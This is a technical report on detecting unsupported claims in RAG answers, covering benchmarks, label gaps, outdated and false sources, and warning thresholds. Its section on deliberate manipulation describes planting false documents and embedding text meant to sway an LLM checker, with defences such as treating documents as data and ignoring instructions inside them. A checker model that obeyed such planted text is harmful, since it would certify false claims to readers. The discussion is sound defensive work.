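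Long errors also count for more than short ones, because Yu and colleagues add up the characters from all answers before they calculate F1. If a test contained ten wrong dates of 11 characters each and ten invented sentences of 100 characters each, a detector that found all the invented sentences but none of the dates would have a recall of 90%.

A detector can get a decent F1 for whole answers without distinguishing faulty answers from sound ones. When half of the answers are faulty, a detector that flags everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. When Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested a version of MiniCheck on computer code for *Beyond Document Grounding*, it flagged every answer. On the same test, Nemotron 3 Ultra, a very large open model from NVIDIA, had an F1 of 0.70 for whole answers, hardly better than flagging everything, and 0.22 when scored by character.

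### RAGTruth and the errors its annotators missed

RAGTruth (2024), the source of many of the scores in the previous section, contains models' summaries of news articles, answers to questions from retrieved passages, and prose versions of structured data about businesses ("data-to-text"). Of these outputs, 15,090 are for training detectors and 2,700 are for testing them. Annotators gave each faulty span one of four labels: obvious conflict with the source, subtle conflict, obvious addition, or subtle addition.

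According to a summary by the blogger Cobus Greyling, two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed large differences. Their agreement was 91.8% on whole answers but only 78.8% on spans. Even when the two agreed, both could have missed the same error.

The original RAGTruth annotators seem to have overlooked many hallucinations. In 2025 Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++, for which two annotators independently rechecked 408 of the test answers. The number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five answers to about two per answer. Yu and colleagues then re-labelled 2,675 answers from all three tasks to make RAGTruth-Enhance. They found 3.1 times as many spans as the original labels contained and 1.68 times as many hallucination cases, including 676 answers in which the original annotators had marked nothing.

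Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 newly marked spans by type:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another; the answer calls it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
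| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A fraternity would have to establish financial damage to win a lawsuit; the answer states that it cannot |
| The model's prior knowledge | 8% | "Joe Doe" in the source becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10% | |

Missing labels make a detector seem less precise than it is. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 real errors and the annotators marked a random 40 of them. A detector finds 80 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. About 32 of its warnings match a label, and the other 48 count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 40% when its true precision is 100%. If the annotators marked mostly obvious errors, which detectors also find more easily, measured recall will be too high.

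LettuceDetect's scores moved in both of these directions when the labels changed. The ranges in the first row cover its two versions:

| Labels | Precision, answers | Recall, answers | Precision, characters | Recall, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RAGTruth | 77–80% | 76–78% | 59–65% | 52–54% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 91% | 55% | 73% | 29% |
| RAGTruth++ | 92% | 23% | 91% | 14% |

RAGTruth++ has no data-to-text answers, so its row is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, when annotators marked more errors, more of LettuceDetect's warnings proved correct, but it also proved to have missed more errors. Training on RAGTruth's original labels probably contributed to the low recall, since the model would have learned to ignore the kinds of error that the original annotators ignored.

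Missing labels probably also explain part of GPT-5's low character-level precision (31% on the original labels), since the original labels lack two thirds of the spans labeled in RAGTruth-Enhance.

### Whether the new labels have a bias of their own

To make RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues had a language model audit every answer. Two of them then independently reviewed the 1,546 answers (58%) on which the model disagreed with the original labels. The rest kept their old labels, so any error that both the original annotators and the model missed is still unmarked. A detector built on a similar model will tend to miss the same errors, but this won't lower its score. The team inspected 70 of the unreviewed answers and found the labels over 98% accurate, meaning at most one was wrong. A sample that small still can't rule out an error rate of several percent.

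The reviewers had also designed RT4CHART, one of the detectors under test, and may have judged the many doubtful cases the way it does. For example, a reasonable editor might accept "a common route" as a paraphrase of "the easiest place to enter", so some of the increase must come from a stricter standard rather than from oversights.

But RT4CHART also led on RAGTruth++, which others labelled, so its own team's labels can't explain all of its lead. Its F1 for whole answers there was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best rival, a commercial detector from Vectara. On RAGTruth-Enhance the gap was smaller, 0.845 against 0.724.

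The F1 scores on RAGTruth-Enhance are also inflated because so many of the answers are faulty. If the 676 newly faulty answers account for the rise to 1.68 times the original number, the total went from about 1,000 to nearly 1,700, or roughly 60% of the set. Flagging every answer would then give an F1 of about 0.75, which is higher than Vectara's score and not very far below RT4CHART's.

### Planting errors in code, tool output and documents

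If a program inserts the errors, it knows exactly where they are. Kovács and colleagues used this approach to build 74,285 test and training examples, half of them with errors. The sources are computer code, tool output (text that a program returns to a developer or coding agent, such as test results), research papers, Wikipedia articles and READMEs, the introductory files of software projects. Each faulty example took several steps:

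1. The team started from a correct answer. For code, this was a fix that programmers had made to a real bug. For the other sources, it was usually an answer that a language model wrote from the source text.
2. A language model proposed one or two small replacements, such as a wrong version number or a function that does not exist.
3. A program made the replacement and recorded its position. It rejected the attempt if, for example, the replacement was too long or the "invented" name did occur in the source. About half of the attempts on code failed these checks.

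For code, the team also added the definitions of functions that the correct answer used. Otherwise a real function could look invented just because its definition was in another file.

The review of the test set covered only the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, a second round judged the flagged examples blindly, and the authors settled disputes by reading the original code. They kept 2,015 of 2,038 examples and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans. Of 44 disputed errors, 41 were real, and the other three matched the original code. The remaining sources received only automatic checks. A model wrote most of the "correct" answers in those sources, so some may contain unlabelled mistakes.

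Kovács and colleagues trained a new version of LettuceDetect, with 2 billion parameters, on these examples together with RAGTruth and PsiloQA. PsiloQA is a set of questions about Wikipedia in 14 languages, whose makers withheld the articles so that models would make errors. The table compares the new detector with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that received a general prompt and no training for the task:

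| Source | Origin of the errors | New detector, answers (F1) | New detector, characters (F1) | gpt-oss-120b, characters (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Planted | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | Planted | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | Planted | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| READMEs | Planted | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | Planted | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| PsiloQA | Provoked | 0.97 | 0.73 | – |
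| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.82 | 0.57 | – |
| All | | 0.92 | 0.689 | – |

On code, the older LettuceDetect scored only 0.17 at the character level, and the best untrained judge, Nemotron with a prompt written for code, reached 0.22. The judges found many of the errors, but about 87% of the text they flagged was actually correct. They often marked new code as unsupported because it was not in the source, but a bug fix has to contain new code. A judge should check whether that code follows from the request.

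The comparison favours the new detector in two ways. The detector was trained on thousands of errors planted by the same models, using the same prompts, as the errors in the test, so it may partly be recognising patterns typical of those models and prompts. Both judges were also open-weight models, and the best available judges might score higher than 0.22.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

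*Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers build such tests, distinguishes natural errors, which models make in normal use, from provoked errors, which researchers cause by making the task harder, and planted errors, which someone writes in. It warns that a detector's performance on planted errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. The new LettuceDetect's scores are consistent with this. For documents, its span-level F1 was 0.75 to 0.87 on planted errors, 0.73 on provoked errors and 0.57 on the natural errors in RAGTruth. Missing labels in RAGTruth probably account for part of the drop.

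Planted errors are also likely to be easier to detect than natural ones. For documents, Kovács and colleagues prompted for small replacements that a reader could detect from the source alone. Over half of the newly marked spans in RAGTruth-Enhance are generalisations and inferences, which often run through a whole sentence and leave every name and number intact. A planted wrong date looks much like one that occurs naturally, so tests with planted errors should be more informative about dates, numbers and names than about overclaims.

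Qiu and colleagues tested whether planted errors rank detectors in the same order as natural errors do. They ran 14 language models on errors the researchers had planted and on 400 texts from collections of natural errors. The correlation between accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on natural ones was 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. For logs of AI agents at work, the correlation was only 0.17. Even where the correlation is high, every model could still be less accurate on natural errors than on planted ones.

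Training on planted errors is riskier than testing on them. When Qiu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 5,000 of their examples, the models improved on new examples of the same kind and on outside tests in Chinese, but got worse on outside tests of English text and agent logs.

Tests with planted errors also make mismatches far more common than they are in real use, since typically half of the examples are faulty. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews from a machine learning conference with the papers under review and found 20 false statements about the papers, a rate of about 1.7%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty reviews and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, would be 90% on a balanced test but about 14% on these reviews, where it would raise 18 correct warnings and about 114 false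 alarms.

### Frontier models as judges

Some of the most recent scores for leading commercial models come from Qiu and colleagues, who tested them in 2026. Half of the examples contained errors, so guessing gives 50%, and a model that answered "uncertain" got half a point:

| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Agent logs, English | Agent logs, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 84.4% | 72.3% | 64.6% |
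| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 77.6% | 72.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 63.1% | 72.4% | 50.5% |

The text columns are weak evidence about RAG, because the models had to find the errors from memory, with no source text. The agent logs are closer to the task, because the model had to compare each step with the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the tools' results. Most models did no better than guessing on the Chinese logs, but some of the labels were bad. In a hand check, only 84% of the errors planted in the Chinese logs were valid, compared with 92% in the English logs.

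Locating errors was again harder than noticing them. On English text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 73% for finding the faulty spans, and GPT-5.4 had 43%. Scores were this low even though another language model matched the spans by meaning, which made exact boundaries less important. Newer models have since replaced all four and probably do better, but these figures can't show by how much.

### Long documents, tables and other languages

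*LongNovel* (2026) tests judges on sources far longer than RAGTruth's. Its makers took stretches of Chinese and English novels, from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and paired them with summaries, half of which contained errors. Some of the errors came from models that had summarised the text, and others were planted. The scores are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 0.50:

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
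|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

*LongNovel* describes a general decline in performance with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did not decline. The longest length had only 100 summaries, so the margins of error are wide, from 0.75 to 0.90 for DeepSeek and from 0.65 to 0.82 for GPT-5.2. Common failures included flagging a faithful summary because its wording differed from the novel's, and offering a "correction" identical to the original sentence. Novels are probably harder to check than manuals or policies because a judge has to infer events from dialogue.

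Splitting the summary into pieces and matching each with a passage did not reliably help. At 64,000 tokens, it lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to 0.51 but raised GPT-5.2's from 0.81 to 0.83. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to errors that accumulate as a weak judge checks more pieces.

For tables, the closest evidence is RAGTruth's data-to-text task, whose sources are structured records. Detectors do well there when judging whole answers. SOPO, the trained detector from Dong and colleagues, had an F1 of 92%, against 72% for summaries. But faulty answers seem to be much more common in data-to-text, which makes a high F1 easier to get. Another detector, Trulens, caught over 90% of the faulty answers in both data-to-text and question answering, but its precision was 67% on data-to-text and 23% on question answering. When scored on which characters it flagged, SOPO had an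 F1 of 66% on data-to-text, only slightly above its 64% on question answering. None of these results measure whether a detector detects a figure taken from the wrong row or year, the kind of error that was so common in *NumTrace*.

Results in other languages are somewhat lower than in English. PsiloQA's usual measure divides the number of characters that both the detector and the labels mark by the number that either marks. The new LettuceDetect scored 0.72 in English and 0.69 on average across all 14 languages. An older Qwen model, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.40 in English and 0.38 on average. The new LettuceDetect had trained on all of these languages, so its score may not hold for others. Where a language has no labelled data, researchers can translate data from another language. *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG applications* (Verdha, 2025) used language models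 to translate RAGTruth, mainly into German, to train a detector. The translated data would also lack the labels that RAGTruth is missing.

### What to expect on new material

RT4CHART's results on the corrected labels are a reasonable guide to accuracy on English answers drawn from a few pages of ordinary prose. It caught 72% to 92% of faulty answers, and 78% to 85% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Precision, the second figure, will be lower when the system being checked makes fewer mistakes than the models in RAGTruth did. A small trained detector such as LettuceDetect gives fewer false alarms but may miss half of the faulty answers or more. Both kinds of detector are much worse at locating errors within an answer. Roughly half of the characters that a good detector marks will be faulty, and it will miss about half of the faulty characters.

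These figures can fall a little or a lot when detectors are tested on material unlike their training data. SOPO, which was trained only on RAGTruth, had a balanced accuracy of 76% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of tests from other sources. The older LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth, and its span-level F1 fell from 0.59 on RAGTruth to 0.17 on code.

An operator can get a better estimate by labelling a few hundred answers from its own system. Two people should mark the mismatches before they see the detector's output. They should then review every warning about a passage they didn't mark, since some will point to mismatches they overlooked. They should also recheck a sample of the answers in which neither they nor the detector found a mismatch.

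Precision is easier to measure than recall. If 80 of 100 warnings are right, the true precision is probably between 71% and 87%. How accurately a test measures recall depends on how many mismatches the sample contains. If there are only 20 and the detector catches 16, its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting wrong dates and names in the system's correct answers is an easy way to get more mismatches, but it measures recall only for those kinds of error.

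## When the retrieved documents are incomplete, wrong or manipulated

A detector tests whether an answer agrees with the source text, so it may flag correct claims if some of the text is missing and accept wrong ones if a document is outdated or false. We can learn little about these errors from the tests in the previous section, because most of them supply the whole source and treat it as correct.

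### When the detector has less text than the model had

The model that writes an answer and the detector that checks it are usually separate programs, and they don't always receive the same text. The detector may have a lower length limit, or a program that converts web pages to plain text may drop the tables. In a conversation, the detector may get only the latest question and answer. Suppose the £4.2 million cost of the Harlow Bridge repairs appeared only in a table that the conversion dropped. The detector would label both the cost and the council's £2.8 million share as absent, although both are correct.

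Kovács and colleagues saw a similar failure in the reasoning of language models that judged computer code. The models had only part of each software project, and they treated the gaps as evidence that the answer had invented a function. To reduce such gaps, the team had already added definitions from the project and descriptions of outside library functions, which it looked up in an online index.

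Missing text can also hide errors. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. Half of the answers contained planted errors. A detector limited to about 8,000 tokens received a shortened source in 95% of cases and had a recall of 6%, compared with 55% for one limited to 32,000 tokens. It is unclear why the first detector accepted so many claims without evidence. Perhaps it had learned from complete sources to flag only claims that visibly contradict the text. If so, the same missing page can cause false alarms with one detector and missed errors with another.

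A higher limit has its own drawbacks. On RAGTruth's short sources, the 32,000-token detector had an F1 of 0.53 for locating errors, against 0.62 for LettuceDetect. Regulatory filings can exceed even the higher limit, at more than 100,000 tokens. Speed is less of an obstacle, as the detector processed 24,000 tokens in only 63 milliseconds. Training on short sources also causes problems. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes detectors that were trained on sources cut to 1,200 characters and lost 5 to 8 points of balanced accuracy on other data, where sources averaged about 3,000 characters.

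The best remedy is to save the exact prompt that the model received and give all of it to the detector, including the instructions, earlier turns and tool results. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has its judge check all of these, and the current date, before it flags anything. The judge needs the date to recognize when an agent has calculated an expiry date from it rather than invented one.

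### True claims that the documents do not contain

Even when a detector has the full source, it will find claims that the model added from its training. Many of these claims are true, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag them.

On the strict view, an answer should stick to the retrieved documents. Yu and colleagues take this position for cases such as subscription terms, where the company's document determines the right answer. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) extend it to climate science in *Listen to the Context*. They argue that models will inevitably make things up about rare facts, and that readers can verify an answer only if everything in it comes from the documents. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts any clinical claim that goes beyond the guideline passages as unfaithful. This seems right for medicine,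 because a dose that is usual elsewhere may differ from the one in the local guideline.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue instead that an unsupported claim is an error only if it is false. They gave small models 76 questions with three Wikipedia passages each, then labelled every claim in the answers for whether the passages supported it and whether it was true. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the passages did not support 63% of the claims, but only 6% of all claims were false. By these labels, at least 85% of the unsupported claims were true, so a detector that marked all of them would mostly have marked correct statements.

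That result exaggerates the problem, because the prompt told the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. The labels also somewhat overstate how many claims are true, because a language model assigned them first and people rechecked only the claims it had called false or unverifiable. In a sample, about one in ten of its "true" labels was wrong.

If true additions are acceptable, the system needs another way to find the false ones. Fadeeva and colleagues combine two estimates:

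P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

A small entailment model estimates the probability that the passages support the claim. For the last term, the program removes the passages from the prompt and measures the probability that the answering model still assigns to the claim's wording. This assumes that a model that learned a fact in training will give it a high probability without the passages.

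This check is too weak to use alone. In the long answers, the main version of the method found false claims with an average precision of 0.08 to 0.17, depending on the model, compared with about 0.06 for flagging claims at random. Among the Llama model's unsupported claims, the probability without the passages had an AUROC of only 0.67.

Searching more documents is a better second check because it can find a passage to show the reader. Thulke and colleagues tested ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, by giving it five short excerpts per question from a collection of reports and papers. The excerpts supported 30% of its claims. When the team searched the whole collection for each claim, the figure rose to 61%, so the second search found support for roughly 44% of the previously unsupported claims. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose only from 67% to 72%, which means the search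 found support for about 15% of the unsupported claims. The second search seems to help most with a model that makes little use of its passages. ClimateGPT learned this behaviour partly from training examples in which the answers went beyond the attached text. When one group of these examples was left out of training, the share of claims supported by the excerpts rose to 57%.

*RH-RAG* (2026) automates this kind of search. It turns each unsupported or contradicted claim into a query, fetches up to five passages and revises the text, repeating the cycle at most three times. Searching again is riskier for claims the sources contradict than for claims they don't mention. An old forum page may well support a wrong statement about a company's refund policy, and a query made from the claim's own words may favour pages that repeat the same mistake.

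Strict checking suits contracts, prices, company policies and clinical guidelines. It also suits summaries, because readers assume that everything in a summary comes from the original, so even a true addition misleads them about what the original contains. For general questions about history or science, it makes more sense to search elsewhere first and cite any passage that supports the claim. If the search finds none, the system can treat the claim as absent. *EVA-Bench* takes a middle course by letting its voice agents mention common knowledge, such as usual check-in times, as long as no tool result contradicts it.

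### When documents disagree

Retrieved documents often contradict each other. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence, even when the question is clear.

Suppose the Harlow Bridge collection has two council pages on the weight limit. One from 2021 gives 7.5 tonnes, and one from March 2024 gives 18 tonnes. If the AI answers 7.5 tonnes, a detector that accepts a claim when any passage supports it will label the claim supported. RT4CHART's first stage lets any contradiction outweigh support, so it will label the claim contradicted. A reader can't learn from either label that the council has published two figures.

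ConflictScore keeps the verdicts apart. A language model compares each claim with each document separately and decides whether the document supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two numbers then describe the whole answer. The first is the share of its claims that are in conflict. The second is the average over all claims of

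contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For the weight limit, this ratio is 1/2. If nine other pages also gave 7.5 tonnes, it would fall to 1/11.

Liu and colleagues tested the conflict labels on 2,293 examples, each with one claim and several documents. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, precision was 98% and recall was 90%. The team examined 50 document verdicts that disagreed with the benchmark. Of these disagreements, 28 were due to faulty benchmark labels, some of them out of date, and another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. One article reported research suggesting that cats can read human emotions, then concluded that no evidence shows they can.

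Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because over half of the test examples contained a conflict. The method did worst on matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, where it reported a conflict in 16% of the examples that had none. If only a quarter of such claims were in conflict, about a third of its reports would be false alarms. That estimate is rough because it is based on 79 examples without a conflict.

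Comparing each claim with each document separately also takes time. Checking ten claims against ten documents requires 100 judgements, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, each claim took nearly ten seconds. Putting all the documents into one prompt is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

Once the verdicts are separate, a checker can report the disagreement: "The council's 2021 page gives 7.5 tonnes, and its March 2024 page gives 18 tonnes." To do this, it needs to store the document, date and quotation behind each verdict. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) proposes that a system answer directly when its sources agree, explain the disagreement when it matters, and decline to answer when there is too little evidence.

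Asking the model to acknowledge disagreement seems to achieve little. Liu and colleagues had models write short reports from conflicting sources. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute lowered the share of conflicting claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports only from 51% to 50%. The small drop may partly reflect how they measured conflict. If a report sets out what each source says, a splitter can turn it into two claims that each contradict the other source, so the score doesn't reflect the report's balance. A checker should therefore keep attributions such as "according to the 2021 page" in the claim and test the claim against that page.

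### When a document is out of date

The two weight limits differ because a newer limit replaced the one on the 2021 page. If the system had retrieved only that page, it would have found no disagreement to report, and the outdated limit would have passed as supported.

Outdated documents can make a model's answers worse than having no documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed their position. When they added an outdated document to questions that models had answered correctly without one, 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. With an explicit instruction to follow the document, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. An instruction meant to stop a model from adding facts can therefore also make it repeat obsolete ones, which is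 a problem for the strict view. A detector that tests only for support would accept these wrong answers because they match the document.

Document dates help if the system has them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) uses a prompt that labels each document with its date, if known, fixes the year that words such as "current" refer to, and asks for the latest value that still holds in that year. A checker can apply the same test to a claim. The publication date is only a guide, though, because a page from 2024 may repeat a figure from 2021.

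Fixed rules are another option. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) presents MemStrata, a system that stores each fact in three parts, such as "Harlow Bridge", "weight limit" and "7.5 tonnes". When a newer fact has the same first two parts but a different third, MemStrata retires the old one. Ordinary retrieval can't tell which statement is current, because both are almost equally similar to the question. According to the paper, ordinary RAG gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and MemStrata almost never did, but the developers were testing their own system. The rule also assumes that the newest statement is right, so one mistaken recent page could displace a correct value. Keeping both values with their dates would be safer, and a checker needs them anyway for questions about the past.

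### When the document is false

Fadeeva and colleagues found that comparing answers with their sources performed poorly at detecting errors when some of the documents were false. They had GPT-4o rewrite half the retrieved passages to include plausible mistakes, such as altered dates, people and places, and tested several ways to rank short answers by how likely they were to be wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the entailment model that compared answers with passages scored −0.03. The answering model's own probability, with the passages removed, scored 0.41. Their combined method scored 0.48.

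The model's memory was useful here because the questions were general trivia, but it would not help with a question about the weight limit of a local bridge. Memory can also be wrong when a document reports a change that occurred after the model's training. A disagreement between the model's memory and a document could therefore mean that the document is false or that the model is out of date.

*RAG-Stress* (2026) compares two instructions for handling documents that may be wrong. The strict instruction is to answer from the documents "even if the documents appear mistaken". The soft one is to prefer the model's own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. A checker doesn't have to choose between these approaches, because it can keep the label "supported" and add a note that the model's own knowledge differs. The note gives readers a reason to look for a second source.

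### Deliberate manipulation

Some documents are deliberately false. Anyone who can add text to the collection, for example by editing a public page that the system searches, may be able to make a false claim appear supported. If the checker is a language model, text inside a document may also influence its verdict. The scores for RT4CHART, MiniCheck and LettuceDetect come from tests on documents that nobody wrote to mislead a checker, so they don't show how well these tools would resist manipulation. The evidence for the defences below is mostly indirect.

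The first defence is to treat documents strictly as data. The operator keeps them separate from the checker's instructions, tells the checker to ignore any instructions they contain, and gives it no tools or permissions beyond returning a label and a quotation. This limits the damage from a successful manipulation to a wrong label, but can't rule that out, because a language model processes its instructions and the documents as one sequence of tokens. A small detector that outputs only probabilities is a useful second check because it doesn't follow written instructions, although misleading text could still cause it to make errors.

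Plain code that compares dates, numbers and names is harder to manipulate. If a document led the judge to accept Maria Holt as the engineer, code would still report that her name is missing from the source. When Mulakkayala and colleagues rewrite faulty claims, they use code to look for numbers, dates and names that are missing from the source, then a language model to verify the new text. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. They did not test this combination against manipulation, and the code's name check would not catch the false claim if the planted text contained Maria Holt's name.

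Fixed checks can also reject many claims. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tests claims about structured data with four checks, on the identifiers of the cited evidence, the names, the numbers and the type of claim. The checks rejected 80% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 48% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that these are not rates of false statements, since the checks enforce a fixed format and do not verify every fact in the prose. Nearly all the claims that still failed after one repair attempt failed the claim-type check.

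Requiring independent sources addresses the planted document itself. The closest evidence is from the *ConflictScore* tests, some of which mixed genuine passages with false ones that researchers had inserted. One set, for example, included conflicting years for the founding of the University of Warsaw. Liu and colleagues detected 88% to 94% of the conflicts in these sets, and at least 95% of the conflicts they reported were real. But the false passages were not designed to fool a checker, and the method can find a conflict only if the system has also retrieved a genuine document.

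Several pages can share one origin or one mistake, so counting documents is not enough. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in their sources and let them answer again. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because four authoritative-looking documents said that chewing was illegal. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight. When the team first had a model rate how trustworthy each document was, accuracy for one model rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%. A rule that requires two independent sources should count ten copies of a press release as one. It will also hold back many correct claims about local or specialised subjects that have only one source.

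The last defence is to show where each passage came from, including the publisher, the date and whether outsiders can edit the page. A program can confirm that a cited passage exists in the collection, as Gupta's first check does for evidence identifiers, but that doesn't make the passage trustworthy. Somebody still has to judge whether the council's website is a better source for a weight limit than an anonymous post. If a page later turns out to be false, the operator can also use the record of sources to find and recheck every answer that relied on it.

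## Choosing which mismatches to report

A detector can check every claim in an answer, but readers will look into only a few warnings before they start to ignore them. The system therefore has to choose which warnings to show. This is hardest when mismatches are rare, because even a fairly good detector then produces mostly false alarms.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

The judge that Mulakkayala and colleagues used gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1, and their system flags claims that score below 0.50. They also tried other thresholds and compared the flags with RAGTruth's annotations for 6,921 claims. Of these, 1,206 overlapped an error that the annotators had marked, and 5,715 did not. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of those 5,715 claims that the judge flagged:

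| Flag claims scoring below | Claims flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 1,098 | 46% | 79% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.70 | 2,859 | 1,059 | 1,800 | 37% | 88% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33% | 91% | 39% |

The 40% precision at the 0.50 threshold applies only to this sample, where the base rate was 17%. For any other base rate *b*, Bayes' rule gives

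precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Take 1,000 claims with a base rate of 2%. They include 20 mismatches, and the judge flags about 17 of them. It also flags 27% of the 980 sound claims, which is about 266. Only 17 of the 283 warnings, or 6%, are right. An answer with 20 claims would carry between five and six warnings, and usually all of them would be wrong.

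| Base rate | Warnings per 20 claims | Share of warnings that are right | Most warnings are right if the false-alarm rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7 | 6% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.0 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 17% (the sample) | 7.5 | 40% | 18% |
| 33% | 9.3 | 61% | 42% |

At a base rate of 2%, most warnings would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell from 27% to below about 1.8%. Even the strictest threshold that Mulakkayala and colleagues tried, 0.10, would raise the share of correct warnings to only 8%.

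Some real systems do have base rates this low. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The best one combined keyword search with GPT-5. On data protection questions, its answers averaged 18 claims, of which 1.5% were unsupported or contradicted, and 80% of the answers had no such claims. A checker with a 27% false-alarm rate would put at least one warning on almost all of those sound answers. In Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, the cited text failed to support 33% of the claims.

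The 6% figure is probably too low. The 6,921 claims came from answers that another detector had already flagged, and 81% of those answers contained a marked error, compared with 35% of the whole test set. Sound claims in flagged answers may be harder to judge than sound claims elsewhere. Some of the 1,549 "false alarms" were also correct warnings, because RAGTruth's labels miss some errors. If half of them were correct, about 11% of warnings would be right at a base rate of 2%. If four fifths were, about 22% would be right.

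### Getting the false-alarm rate down

A second check on each flagged claim can remove most false alarms. The best evidence comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which audited the notes that three AI products wrote from 142 medical consultations, using the consultation transcripts as the source text. One model flagged 5,898 possible errors as important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled any disagreement. Only 618 remained. A doctor on the team reviewed 21 of these and upheld 20, and an independent clinician reviewed 12 and upheld them all.

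The reviewing model's instructions mattered more than the number of reviewers. Fox and colleagues found that the same model upheld 9.3% of a sample of the proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Adding the second model and the tie-break to the strict reviewer changed the result by only one percentage point. An instruction such as "reject the finding if there is any reasonable defence of the text" therefore works much like a threshold for upholding findings.

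Strict review also discards real errors. The two clinicians reviewed 13 findings that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. The audit cost about 94 cents a note, which is affordable for a medical record but expensive for a search answer. It also counted facts missing from the notes, which this report does not treat as mismatches.

Programs that look for bugs in code have the same problem. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 warnings from one such program at Tencent, of which 328 were false. When GPT-4o reviewed them with a plain prompt, it removed 45% of the false alarms and kept 66% of the real bugs. A more elaborate method first worked out which conditions had to hold for execution to reach the suspected bug, then had a model reason about them. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms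 and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs.

Suppose a second check on claims could remove 94% of the false alarms and keep 88% of the correct warnings. The false-alarm rate would fall from 27% to 1.6%, and nearly half of the warnings would be correct at a base rate of 2%. Recall would drop from 86% to about 76%. This is optimistic, since code follows stricter logic than prose, but it suggests the second check should use better evidence instead of just asking another model to read the same text.

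### Weighing the benefit of a warning against its cost

A warning that has only a 6% chance of being right may still be worth showing if the error could hurt someone. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is a mismatch, *B* the benefit of a correct warning and *C* the cost of a false one. The system should warn when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

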